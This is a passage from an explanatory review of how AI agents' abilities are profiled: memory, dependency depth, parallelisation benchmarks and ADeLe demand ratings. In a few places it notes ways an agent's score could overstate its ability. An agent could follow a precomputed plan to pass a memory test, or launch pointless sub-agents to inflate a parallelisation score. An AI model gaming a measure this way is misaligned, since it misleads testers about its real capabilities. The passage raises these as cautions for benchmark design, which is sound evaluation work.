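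Adding as many distracting facts as useful ones to the list also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from over 70% to about 20% in mazes with depths of 40 to 60. Shuffling the facts made little difference. The exponential curve fits only loosely, since it predicts at most 63% success at these depths without distractions.

seqBench measures how far a model can get through a chain of steps. Models often failed by leaving out a necessary action, such as fetching a key. The omission could come from poor planning or from losing track of a fact, and knowing only how far the model got isn't enough to tell which.

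### Four kinds of memory in MemoryAgentBench

Memory tests face the opposite problem, because a question about remembered facts may also need reasoning. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench that divides memory into four abilities:

- **Accurate retrieval** is finding a particular piece of earlier information, such as a detail from a long conversation.
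- **Test-time learning** is picking up a new skill from examples during use. In one task, the agent sees bank customers' messages with labels and then labels new ones.
- **Long-range understanding** is combining information from a whole text, for example to summarise a novel.
- **Selective forgetting** is replacing old information when newer information contradicts it.

The agent receives the text in pieces, with an instruction to memorise each one, and gets the questions only at the end. This resembles a long series of conversations more closely than a single large document does.

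Hu and colleagues tested several memory systems with the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Three of them had almost the same average score out of 100, but different profiles:

| Memory system | Retrieval | Learning | Understanding | Forgetting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent text in the context window | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
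| Graph-based search (HippoRAG-v2) | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 41.6 |

The differences make sense given how the systems work. GPT-4o-mini's context window holds 128,000 tokens, but the retrieval texts average between 197,000 and 534,000, so the first system had dropped the oldest material. The search systems could still find it, but they pass only a few excerpts to the model, which makes it hard to summarise a novel well.

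Selective forgetting was hard for every system. In the test, an agent gets numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, with instructions to trust the newer fact. Questions need either one fact, such as the country where a tool was created, or several chained together, such as where a person's spouse died. No system scored above 28% on the chained questions.

Hu and colleagues checked whether these questions were simply too difficult by giving two OpenAI models shorter texts. Their results form a small factorial experiment:

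| Model | One fact, 6,000 tokens | One fact, 32,000 tokens | Chained facts, 6,000 tokens | Chained facts, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 88% | 28% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 61% | 80% | 14% |

GPT-4o failed most chained questions even with the short text, so much of its difficulty lay in connecting the facts. o4-mini could connect them in a short text but failed when the text was longer. A tester using only the hardest combination would have missed this difference and given both models equally low memory scores.

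*CMI-Mem* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to manage their memory, describes the four abilities as "orthogonal", or independent. Hu and colleagues make the weaker claim that they are complementary. Each ability has its own datasets, which differ in format, length and scoring, so a gap between an agent's scores on two abilities may partly reflect those differences. The four abilities also leave out some uses of memory. An agent may recall a fact when asked and still fail to act on it, so *MemoryArena* (2026) tests whether an agent can use what it learned in earlier sessions to complete later tasks.

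### Eight operations and four controls

Anand, Wang and Du examined how far a tester can separate such demands in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (November 2026). They built a small artificial workflow in which every task requires exactly eight operations. The agent must track one or more values, each a number from 0 to 7. For each operation, it uses one of these values to pick the right option from a list of candidates. The operation then adds a known amount to one of the values, wrapping around to 0 after 7. For example, a value of 5 becomes 3 when an operation adds 6.

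A wrong choice ends the task, and so does attempting an operation too early. Anand and colleagues varied four things:

- **Dependency depth** is the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another: 1, 2, 4 or 8.
- **Candidate count** is the number of options for each operation: 2, 4 or 8.
- **Values to retain** is how many changing values the agent has to track: 1, 2, 4 or 8.
- **Visibility** is whether the agent sees all the current values after each operation or only the latest change.

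When the current values are hidden, the agent can still always work them out by keeping track, because it sees the starting values and every later change.

Before using such a test on an AI model, a researcher needs to know that it can detect a weakness. Anand and colleagues therefore wrote simple programs, called controllers, with known weaknesses. One kept only two values, another checked only one candidate before guessing, and a third chose operations in random order. A controller with none of these limits served as a baseline. They generated 49,152 tasks and ran eight controllers on each.

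The table shows how much four controllers' success rates changed between the lowest and highest setting of each demand, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over the other settings.

| Controller | Depth, 1 to 8 | Candidates, 2 to 8 | Values, 1 to 8 | Current values hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random order | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks one candidate | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
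| Keeps two values | 0 | −2 | −49 | −49 |

The test detected each weakness where it should have, and the results closely matched the theory. For example, a controller that checks four of eight candidates and guesses among the rest has a 5/8 chance of success at each operation. Its chance of completing all eight operations is (5/8)⁸, or 2.33%, and it completed 2.29% of the tasks in one set.

The two figures of −49 in the bottom row come from an interaction between the number of values and whether they were visible. The controller that kept two values always succeeded when the current values were visible, however many there were. When there were eight and they were hidden, it succeeded only about 1% of the time. Its average of about 50% on tasks with eight values is therefore far from its success rate in either condition.

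### Why depth and scheduling freedom move together

The main result concerns depth. With the work fixed at eight operations, greater depth leaves fewer valid orders for doing them. Anand and colleagues calculated the number of valid orders for two arrangements. In the first, the operations form separate chains of equal length. In the second, they form layers, and each layer must be complete before the next begins.

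| Depth | Valid orders, separate chains | Valid orders, layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,320 | 40,320 |
| 2 | 2,520 | 576 |
| 4 | 70 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

At depth 1, no operation depends on another, so the eight operations can run in 8! = 40,320 possible orders. At depth 8, each operation depends on the one before it, so only one order works. At depth 2, there are four chains of two operations. Each chain halves the number of possible orders, leaving 40,320 / 2⁴ = 2,520.

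Raising depth from 1 to 8 therefore also removes all freedom to schedule. If an agent does worse on the deeper tasks, it might have trouble with long chains of dependent steps, or it might schedule carelessly, which matters less when most orders are valid. Comparing the two arrangements helps separate these explanations at intermediate depths. At depth 2, for instance, a random order succeeds one time in 16 with chains but one time in 70 with layers, although depth and work are the same. At depths 1 and 8 the arrangements are identical, so the comparison can't help.

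The tester could restore some scheduling freedom by adding operations. Two separate chains of eight operations have a depth of 8 and 12,870 valid orders. But the agent then has to complete 16 operations, so it has more chances to make errors and more values to update. In one comparison, the controller that kept two values succeeded 13% of the time with four operations and never with 16. Changing depth therefore also means changing either the scheduling freedom or the amount of work. Depth also limits how many operations an agent could run at once, which matters for measuring parallelisation.

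### How a stored plan can defeat a memory test

The number of values in a task doesn't determine how much an agent has to remember while doing it. Anand and colleagues showed this with tasks of 16 operations in which the values were visible only at the start. A controller that kept two values never succeeded, while another solved every task without tracking any values along the way.

The controller did so by planning. The starting values and all later changes were available in advance, so it could simulate the whole task, write down the correct choice for each operation, and follow the list. It still needed memory for the list, but it didn't have to update changing values as it worked. An AI agent could do the same by writing out all its choices before its first action. A tester would then record a perfect score for tracking changing information, even though the agent had calculated its choices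 ahead and read them from its notes.

Agents can also reduce the memory demand when an operation has only two candidates, because they then need to know only whether the value is odd or even, which takes one bit instead of three. The candidate count has a similar weakness, since a controller that indexed the options beforehand succeeded every time, however many candidates there were. An agent may therefore score low on this test because its strategy is poor, or high because its strategy avoids the ability being tested.

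One way to stop an agent from relying on a stored plan is to change the values at random during the task. Anand and colleagues tried this. When they hid the new values, even a perfect memory was useless. With eight operations and four candidates, the best possible agent would make one informed choice and seven guesses, and would succeed once in 4⁷, or 16,384, attempts. When they showed the new values after every operation, the agent didn't need to remember them. A better memory test, which they did not try, might reveal each random change once, as it happens, so that an agent couldn't plan ahead but could still succeed by keeping track of the changes.

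### Trials with language models

Anand and colleagues also tried the workflow on two language models, but these trials were too small to establish a capability profile for either. The first, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is very small by current standards. It completed none of 256 tasks and only 21 of their 2,048 operations. Because it failed at every setting, the results can't show which demand was hardest for it.

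The second was GPT-6 Luna, which the coding assistant Copilot selected automatically. In a pilot of 24 tasks, it completed none of three tasks with the current values hidden and two of three with them visible. The difference could reflect a memory weakness, but it could also be chance, because a model that succeeds half the time would fail three tasks in a row one time in eight.

In a second trial, GPT-6 Luna succeeded on eight of 16 tasks. It scored 50 percentage points higher with eight candidates than with two, although more candidates should make the task harder. Greater depth was associated with slightly better results in the pilot but worse results here. The second trial covered only half of the possible combinations of settings, so the effect of one setting could be confused with an interaction among the other three. Anand and colleagues draw no conclusions about the model's abilities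 and recommend larger samples and several models for the next study.

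## Measuring parallelisation

An agent's answer may not show whether it used parallelisation, which means doing independent parts of a task at the same time. An agent comparing the prices of 50 hotels could look them up one after another or all at once, and might produce the same table either way. A benchmark that scores only the table would then give both approaches the same mark.

The word covers four different activities:

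- **Parallel tool calls.** The agent issues several calls in one turn, such as a weather check and a train search, without waiting for each result.
- **Overlapping actions.** The agent starts something slow, such as boiling water, and does other work in the meantime.
- **Delegation.** A main agent, or orchestrator, splits a task among sub-agents and gives each its own instructions.
- **Merging.** The orchestrator combines the sub-agents' results, removing duplicates and settling contradictions.

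*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) covers a related practice, in which several agents each attempt the whole task and a further step combines their answers. This requires merging answers but not splitting the task, and each extra attempt adds to the total work instead of dividing it.

### What belongs to the model and what to the software

The model chooses which calls to issue together, how to split a task and how to reconcile the results. The scaffold runs the calls, limits their number and collects the output. *The swarm that designs itself*, a blog post by the software vendor Doubleword, describes this division in Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The downloadable model has learned how to split and delegate work, but the software that creates and runs the sub-agents is part of Moonshot's hosted product, so Doubleword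 had to write its own.

Sometimes the software alone determines the speed-up. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a program that spends 28 seconds on preparation and then has a language model score research papers, at about 25 seconds each. Five workers can score papers at once, so five papers take an estimated 53 seconds instead of 155, a speed-up of 2.9. With more papers the estimate rises to 4.3, but it can't reach five because the preparation always comes first. These figures don't measure the model's ability, because it makes no decisions about parallel work.

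The software around a capable model can also limit its performance. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains a small model to issue parallel calls but allows at most three per turn, so twelve independent calls need at least four turns. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) kept the model and task fixed and changed only the framework. Response times ranged from 1.1 to 62 times that of a direct call to the model.

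Models sometimes divide work without being told to. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an orchestrator sent out three to five sub-agents at a time, though the researchers had not required or hinted at this. It gave each sub-agent a separate set of files, because conflicting edits to the same file take a lot of work to merge.

### Work and critical path

Total work and the critical path limit how much time parallel work can save. Total work is the time all the subtasks would take one after another. The critical path is the longest chain of subtasks that must happen in order.

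Suppose a job has twelve five-minute subtasks, and the longest chain contains three of them. The total work is 60 minutes and the critical path is 15 minutes, so:

maximum speed-up = total work / critical path = 60 / 15 = 4

Even a hundred sub-agents could not finish the job in less than 15 minutes. Two sub-agents would need at least 30, because they have 60 minutes of work to share.

The number of sub-agents needed to reach the maximum speed-up depends on how the subtasks are connected. If they form four separate chains of three, four sub-agents can finish in 15 minutes. But if the first ten are independent and the last two must follow them in order, four sub-agents need 15 minutes for the first ten and 25 minutes in all. Their speed-up is 2.4, although the longest chain still has three subtasks.

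Splitting a task and merging the results also take time. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, models parallel running time as the slowest agent's running time plus the time spent on coordination. If coordination takes five minutes, the best possible time for the twelve subtasks rises to 20 minutes and the maximum speed-up falls to 3.

Greater dependency depth also lowers the maximum speed-up. If all eight operations in Anand and colleagues' workflow took equally long, running them in parallel could make the workflow up to eight times as fast at a depth of 1, but no faster at a depth of 8.

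### Scoring speed-up separately

Raw completion time depends on both parallelisation and the model's speed. Suppose two agents each finish the twelve-subtask job in 30 minutes. One takes 2.5 minutes per subtask and does them one at a time. The other takes ten minutes per subtask but runs four at a time, so only the slower model has worked in parallel.

A tester can separate the two by comparing each agent with its own serial time:

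parallelisation score = (serial time − actual time) / (serial time − shortest possible time)

The score is 0 for an agent that does everything in sequence and 1 for one that reaches the limit. In the example, the fast serial agent scores 0 and the slow parallel agent scores 1. An agent that takes five minutes per subtask and finishes in 24 minutes scores (60 − 24) / (60 − 15), or 0.8. A negative score means coordination took more time than working in parallel saved. Tasks with no independent parts have no score, because the serial time and the shortest time are the same.

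The tester should base the serial time on a fixed list of necessary subtasks, since an agent could otherwise raise its score by doing pointless work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on training research agents to delegate, warns of this problem. It measures time in steps and defines the critical path as the main agent's steps plus the longest sub-agent branch from each delegation. Suppose the main agent takes 4 steps and three sub-agents take 5, 6 and 19. The total is 34 steps and the critical path is 23, so the speed-up is about 1.5. If the main agent has a fourth sub-agent repeat the 19-step search, the total rises to 53 and the apparent speed-up to 2.3, but the user gets the answer no sooner.

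Parallelisation results need separate columns for correctness and resource use. Without a check on correctness, an agent that gave up after a minute would look very fast. The tester can report the share of tasks each agent gets right and compare parallelisation scores only on tasks that all the agents get right. For resource use, the tester can report the total number of steps or the money spent.

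### Benchmarks of parallel tool calls

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares breadth, tested with parallel requests, and depth, tested with sequential ones. It has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools from ten areas, such as travel and finance. A parallel request needs several independent calls, such as a flight search and a hotel search. In a sequential request, each call needs the output of the one before. Most requests involve between three and about ten tools. The table shows how often four of the ten models named exactly the right tools.

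| Model | Parallel, direct wording | Parallel, indirect wording | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 44% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 82% | 32% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 16% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 | 68% | 14% | 58% |

Most models did slightly worse on sequential requests, but indirect wording hurt performance far more. For example, asking for "hotels with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score made it harder for models to work out which tools the user needed.

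TRAJECT-Bench does not measure time. In its main tests the model only has to list the calls, so it gets the same score whether or not it would run them together. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) rebuilt the benchmark so that an agent can issue parallel calls and respond to the results.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) timed their agents in *TPS-Bench* on 200 tasks that combine errands such as web searches and calendar checks. The table shows results for three of the seven models on the harder tasks.

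| Model | Subtasks completed | Turns with tool calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 65% | 35.0 | 218 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 2.5 | 77 seconds |
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 1.05 | 171 seconds |

QwQ-32B issued nearly all its calls in a single turn, even when one call needed the result of another. It still took more than twice as long as GPT-4o, so neither the number of turns nor the time taken is a good measure of parallelisation on its own.

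Comparing the same model with and without parallel calls is more informative. When Xu and colleagues made GLM-4.5 issue its calls one at a time, its completion rate rose from 63% to 72%. DeepSeek-R1 slowed from 362 to 424 seconds under the same restriction. Xu and colleagues suggest that working serially gives a model more chances to detect that one subtask depends on another.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 examples, rewarding it for completing tasks and for working in parallel. Its completion rate rose from 27% to 33%, and its time fell from 42 seconds to 36. Much of the time saved may have come from writing less, because its output shrank by more than half while the number of turns fell only from 2.4 to 2.1.

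### Overlapping actions in Robotouille

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated kitchen. In the synchronous tasks, the agent assembles sandwiches and burgers from ingredients that need no cooking. In the asynchronous tasks, some steps take time, so an efficient agent puts the meat on the stove before cutting the lettuce. Each set has ten recipes, with ten variations of each. GPT-4o, using ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning with action, completed 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones.

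Besides scheduling, that gap reflects differences between the recipes and how well the agent follows the kitchen's rules. The asynchronous recipes use more equipment and are longer, with up to 82 steps compared with 63 for the synchronous ones. More than half of the asynchronous failures, and about a quarter of the synchronous ones, came from breaking the rule that each station holds only one item.

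The success score also depends on speed, because a run fails if it takes more than 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. An agent that needs 1.6 times the minimum to serve the meal gets the same zero as one that would never serve it. Among the successful runs, 26 of the 47 synchronous ones took the minimum number of steps, but only one of the 11 asynchronous ones did.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 16% of the time when it started the slow steps early and 6% of the time when it did not. There were only 11 successes in all, so the difference could be due to chance.

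The scaffold also affects success rates on these tasks. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) ran the asynchronous tasks with a looser limit of three times the minimum. Qwen3-235B succeeded on 31% of them with ReAct, but on 72% and 82% with two versions of a graph-based planner.

### Wide search and teams of sub-agents

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks that consist mostly of independent lookups, in which they had to collect many easily found facts into a table. The best of more than ten systems succeeded on only 5% of the tasks, and most scored close to zero.

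Success on WideSearch requires a complete and correct table. If a table has 100 cells and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only about 5% of tables without an error. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains a team of agents for such searches, also reports scores for single cells and rows. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes the main challenge of WideSearch as staying consistent through a long, repetitive task. An agent could do that without working in parallel, so WideSearch allows parallelisation but does not measure it. DeepWideSearch, a set of 220 tasks that *A-MapReduce* (2026) uses, requires more reasoning and checking as the agent collects information.

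Developers now train models specifically to run such searches in parallel. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and left the sub-agents unchanged, which made it easier to tell whose decisions had led to success. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as a sum of three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × completed sub-agent work

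The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink during training because a permanent bonus for parallelism could teach the orchestrator to launch sub-agents it doesn't need. *From Delegation to Coordination* avoids this problem by rewarding only the final result.

The Kimi website reports that in wide searches, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as a team of K2.5 agents to reach the same target. Using the same target separates speed from correctness, but the figure doesn't include the resources the extra agents use. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says that the later K2.6 can direct up to 300 sub-agents. This is a limit on team size, and the reported speed-up is still at most 4.5 times.

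*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. Each of the three groups of tasks mainly tests splitting work, delegating it or merging the results. Orchestrators may not use tools themselves, and they all choose their sub-agents from the same six models so that differences between sub-agents don't distort the comparison. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5.

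SwarmBench also measures the average number of sub-agents running at once, and a "parallelism gain":

parallelism gain = (time of all model calls + time of all tool calls) / elapsed time

Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain while running a moderate number. Extra sub-agents save little time if they wait for one another or repeat work. Unnecessary calls can also inflate the measured gain, because they add to the time in the numerator of the fraction used to calculate it.

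An AI judge also graded how well each orchestrator split, delegated and merged work, and merging received the lowest grades overall. The judge's grades for merging had a correlation of 0.73 with a human's, so they are a reasonable but imperfect guide.

A team of agents usually spends more than a single agent, which could explain its better results. Gao and colleagues therefore let Claude Haiku 4.5 work alone until it had spent as much as a team it led. Its score on long-text generation rose from 26.2 to 31.3, but the team scored 40.5. The team also won on two of the other three tasks. However, the team could use helpers such as GPT-5 mini, which alone scored 33.4 on long-text generation, so some of its advantage may come from better helpers.

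### Whether parallelisation is distinct from planning

No study has tested whether parallelisation is a separate capability from planning. The two probably overlap, because an agent has to work out which steps depend on others before it can plan them or run them in parallel. In TRAJECT-Bench, the scores for direct parallel requests and sequential requests correlate at about 0.95 across the ten models. This suggests a shared ability, but that ability may just be choosing tools, because neither score involves timing.

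The closest test is *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which scored dependency planning and scheduling separately on 300 workflows. For planning, a model had to say which tool calls depend on which. For scheduling, it received the correct dependencies and had to choose a start time for each call without overloading the machine. Within each of the eight models, whether the model got a workflow's dependencies exactly right was almost uncorrelated with how much it overloaded the machine on that workflow (−0.05 to −0.12). Chen and colleagues conclude that strong planning does not imply strong scheduling.

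However, those correlations come from a condition in which the models had no information about how much processing power or memory each call would use, so even an excellent scheduler could not have predicted and avoided an overload. Chen and colleagues also ran a condition that gave the models this information. The table shows each model's planning score, from 0 to 1, and its overload (lower is better) in both conditions.

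| Model | Dependency planning | Overload, usage hidden | Overload, usage shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 4.03 | 2.94 |
| GLM-5 | 0.77 | 4.62 | 3.16 |
| o3 | 0.77 | 4.31 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 3.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.69 | 4.43 | 4.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 4.59 | 4.17 |

Across the eight models, planning correlates with overload at −0.44 when usage is hidden and at −0.92 when it is shown. Models that planned better therefore tended to cause less overload, especially when they could see usage. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and a general difference in ability between stronger and weaker models could produce the same pattern. But the result weakens the case that PeakBench measures two separate abilities.

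The models' schedules were also faster when usage was shown. Running every call in sequence took 15.2 seconds on average, and starting each call as early as possible took 8.6. With usage hidden, the models' schedules took 11.2 to 13.3 seconds, which gives parallelisation scores of 0.29 to 0.61 on the formula above. With usage shown, all eight models scored between 0.90 and 0.97. Much of the apparent difference in parallelisation therefore came from caution about unknown usage.

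SwarmBench gives another reason not to treat a team's accuracy as a measure of parallelisation. Gao and colleagues compared their system with AOrchestra, which also creates sub-agents but runs them one at a time. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, the two systems scored almost the same on wide search, 38.7 and 38.6. The parallel system did better on questions about many documents, 48.8 against 36.0, but the systems differ in other ways besides timing. To isolate the effect of parallel work, a tester would have to run the same orchestrator and sub-agents both in parallel and one at a time.

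## Inferring a profile from what each task demands

Tasks that test one ability at a time take a lot of work to design, and most existing benchmark questions require several. Researchers can still build a profile from ordinary questions if they rate how much of each ability every question requires. They then infer a model's abilities from which questions it gets right. If a model correctly answers chemistry questions that need little logic but fails similar ones that need a lot, its weakness is probably logical reasoning.

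### The 18 scales of ADeLe

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. They called the collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and *Nature* published the study in 2026. They used 18 scales:

- Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities: attention, understanding text, expressing ideas, forming abstractions, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning.
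- Five scales cover knowledge of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences and of everyday life.
- Two scales cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks or online. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete it.

They also recorded each item's "unguessability", the percentage chance that a guess is wrong. A question with four options has an unguessability of 75.

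None of the scales covers memory, apart from knowledge of facts. Zhou and colleagues think that a category such as working memory reveals little about AI systems. Their items are text questions with one correct answer, so ADeLe profiles describe models rather than agents that use tools over many steps.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, if Anne moves Sally's marble in a story while Sally is away, a question about where Sally will look for it might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

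The levels also roughly reflect how many people could answer an item. An item belongs at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly, which requires about three people in 1,000 to know the answer. Each further level makes the group ten times larger. Zhou and colleagues intend this rule to make level 3 in chemistry comparable to level 3 in logic. They derived it from education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb, so the comparison is approximate.

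### Ratings by a language model

Rating every item on every scale takes 289,944 judgements. Zhou and colleagues found that a person needs 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so rating them all by hand would take between 2,900 and 5,800 hours. They used GPT-4o instead. For each judgement, the model received an item and a description of the levels with three examples of each, reasoned step by step, and chose a level.

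Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three of them rating each item. They discussed ratings that differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement with r_WG, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings are as spread out as random choices. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression.

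GPT-4o therefore applied the scales much as their designers did. People outside the project might have interpreted the scales differently. The index is also higher when ratings are close together, even if the raters disagree about which items are more demanding.

### Reading an ability from a success curve

A model might fail a level 3 chemistry item because of the chemistry or because the item also needs level 5 logic. To limit this problem, Zhou and colleagues use only items on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. For natural science at level 3, they keep items rated 3 for natural science and 3 or less for everything else.

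They then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts 50% success. On the 3,785 items that met the condition for natural science, Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3. If the curve had a slope of 1, the model would have a 79% chance of success at level 3 and a 33% chance at level 5.

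The number of hard items in a benchmark affects an ability score less than it affects an average. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of those 3,785 items correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level 5 items 500 times would push its average below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3. Adding new level 5 items could still change the ability score if they were more demanding in other ways. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, they accept that their way of selecting items makes the scores depend on which demands tend to occur together.

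The strongest models score above 5 on some abilities, although the scale stops at 5. These scores depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give that assumed point half of the total weight in the fit. A score of 6 or 7 is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on harder items.

The study profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, all from early 2025 or before. Their overall success rates ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. Knowledge scores rose mainly with model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds. Only about 300 items tested the modelling of other minds, so that result is less certain.

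The ratings also show what a benchmark requires. A set of civil service exam questions, which its designers present as a test of logical reasoning, also made substantial demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could do little to separate strong models from weak ones.

### Predicting success on new questions

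If demand ratings capture what makes a question hard, they should help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this with random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained one for each of the 15 models to predict, from an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, whether the model would pass it.

They compared it with two predictors that work from the wording of the question. One uses word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, and the other is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model given extra training for the task. The supplement adds a simpler comparison, in which GPT-4o gives each question a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5.

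The table shows each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a question the model passed a higher probability of success than a question the model failed. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
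| Language model with extra training | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings were as good as the language model's on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by an average of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the language model. Once the ratings existed, training took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model.

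However, a single difficulty rating scored 0.70 on new benchmarks, only 0.05 less than all the demands together. Some of the advantage also comes from measures other than the ability scales. A random forest using only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. With six of the 19 measures, chosen for their importance to the predictions, the scores were 0.81 and 0.74. Predicting these results required far fewer than 18 separate abilities, though Zhou and colleagues found that the most useful measures varied between model families.

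Prediction also got worse for the strongest model, o1, with AUROC falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger declines partly to a shortage of very hard items.

The random forests never use a model's ability scores, so their success supports the demand ratings more directly than it supports the profiles. Zhou and colleagues also made predictions from the profiles, by comparing each ability score with the task's demand for that ability. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76, only slightly above the 0.73 for a single difficulty rating on familiar tasks, even though the profiles were calculated from the same items used to test the predictions.

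### Estimating all the abilities together

ADeLe estimates one ability at a time and discards items that demand more of another ability. Measurement layouts, which John Burden and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimate all the abilities together and can use every item.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible abilities and updates their probabilities as results come in. Suppose an agent's planning ability is equally likely to be 1 or 3. On an item that needs only planning, at level 2, the basic item response formula gives the agent a 27% chance of success if its ability is 1 and a 73% chance if its ability is 3. After one success, the probability that its ability is 3 rises from 50% to 73%, and after three successes in a row it reaches 95%.

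Items with several demands work in the same way. If the agent fails an item that needs both memory and planning, the estimates for both abilities fall. If it then passes several items that need only memory, the estimate for memory rises again and the one for planning falls further. The method produces a range for each ability, which stays wide when few items provide information about it.

### Averaging and the weakest link

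The estimates depend on how an agent's abilities combine when an item needs more than one. Prunty and colleagues, who used measurement layouts for their workplace profiles, begin with a margin for each ability the item requires:

margin = ability − demand level

A single number, z, combines the margins and replaces the gap between ability and difficulty in the item response formula.

In a compensatory model, z is the average of the margins plus an intercept, α, which raises or lowers the chance of success on every item:

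z = α + average of the margins

A surplus of one ability can then make up for a shortage of another. In a weakest-link model, z depends only on the lowest margin. Prunty and colleagues use a soft minimum, which falls between the two:

z = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of exp(−τ × margin))

The temperature, τ, sets how much the lowest margin counts. The formula becomes ordinary averaging as τ approaches zero and gets closer to the strict minimum as τ grows.

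Suppose an item needs reasoning and memory, α is zero, and an agent has a margin of +2 for reasoning and −1 for memory. The average margin is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success. With a temperature of 1, the soft minimum is −0.36 and the chance is 41%. The strict minimum is −1 and the chance is 27%. The table also shows what happens if either ability improves by one level.

| Margins for reasoning and memory | Averaging | Soft minimum, τ = 1 | Strict minimum |
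|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −1 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| +3 and −1 (better reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| +2 and 0 (better memory) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Both improvements count equally under averaging, but under the soft minimum, better reasoning barely helps and better memory helps a lot. If weak abilities do hold an agent back in this way, a profile is more useful for finding what to repair.

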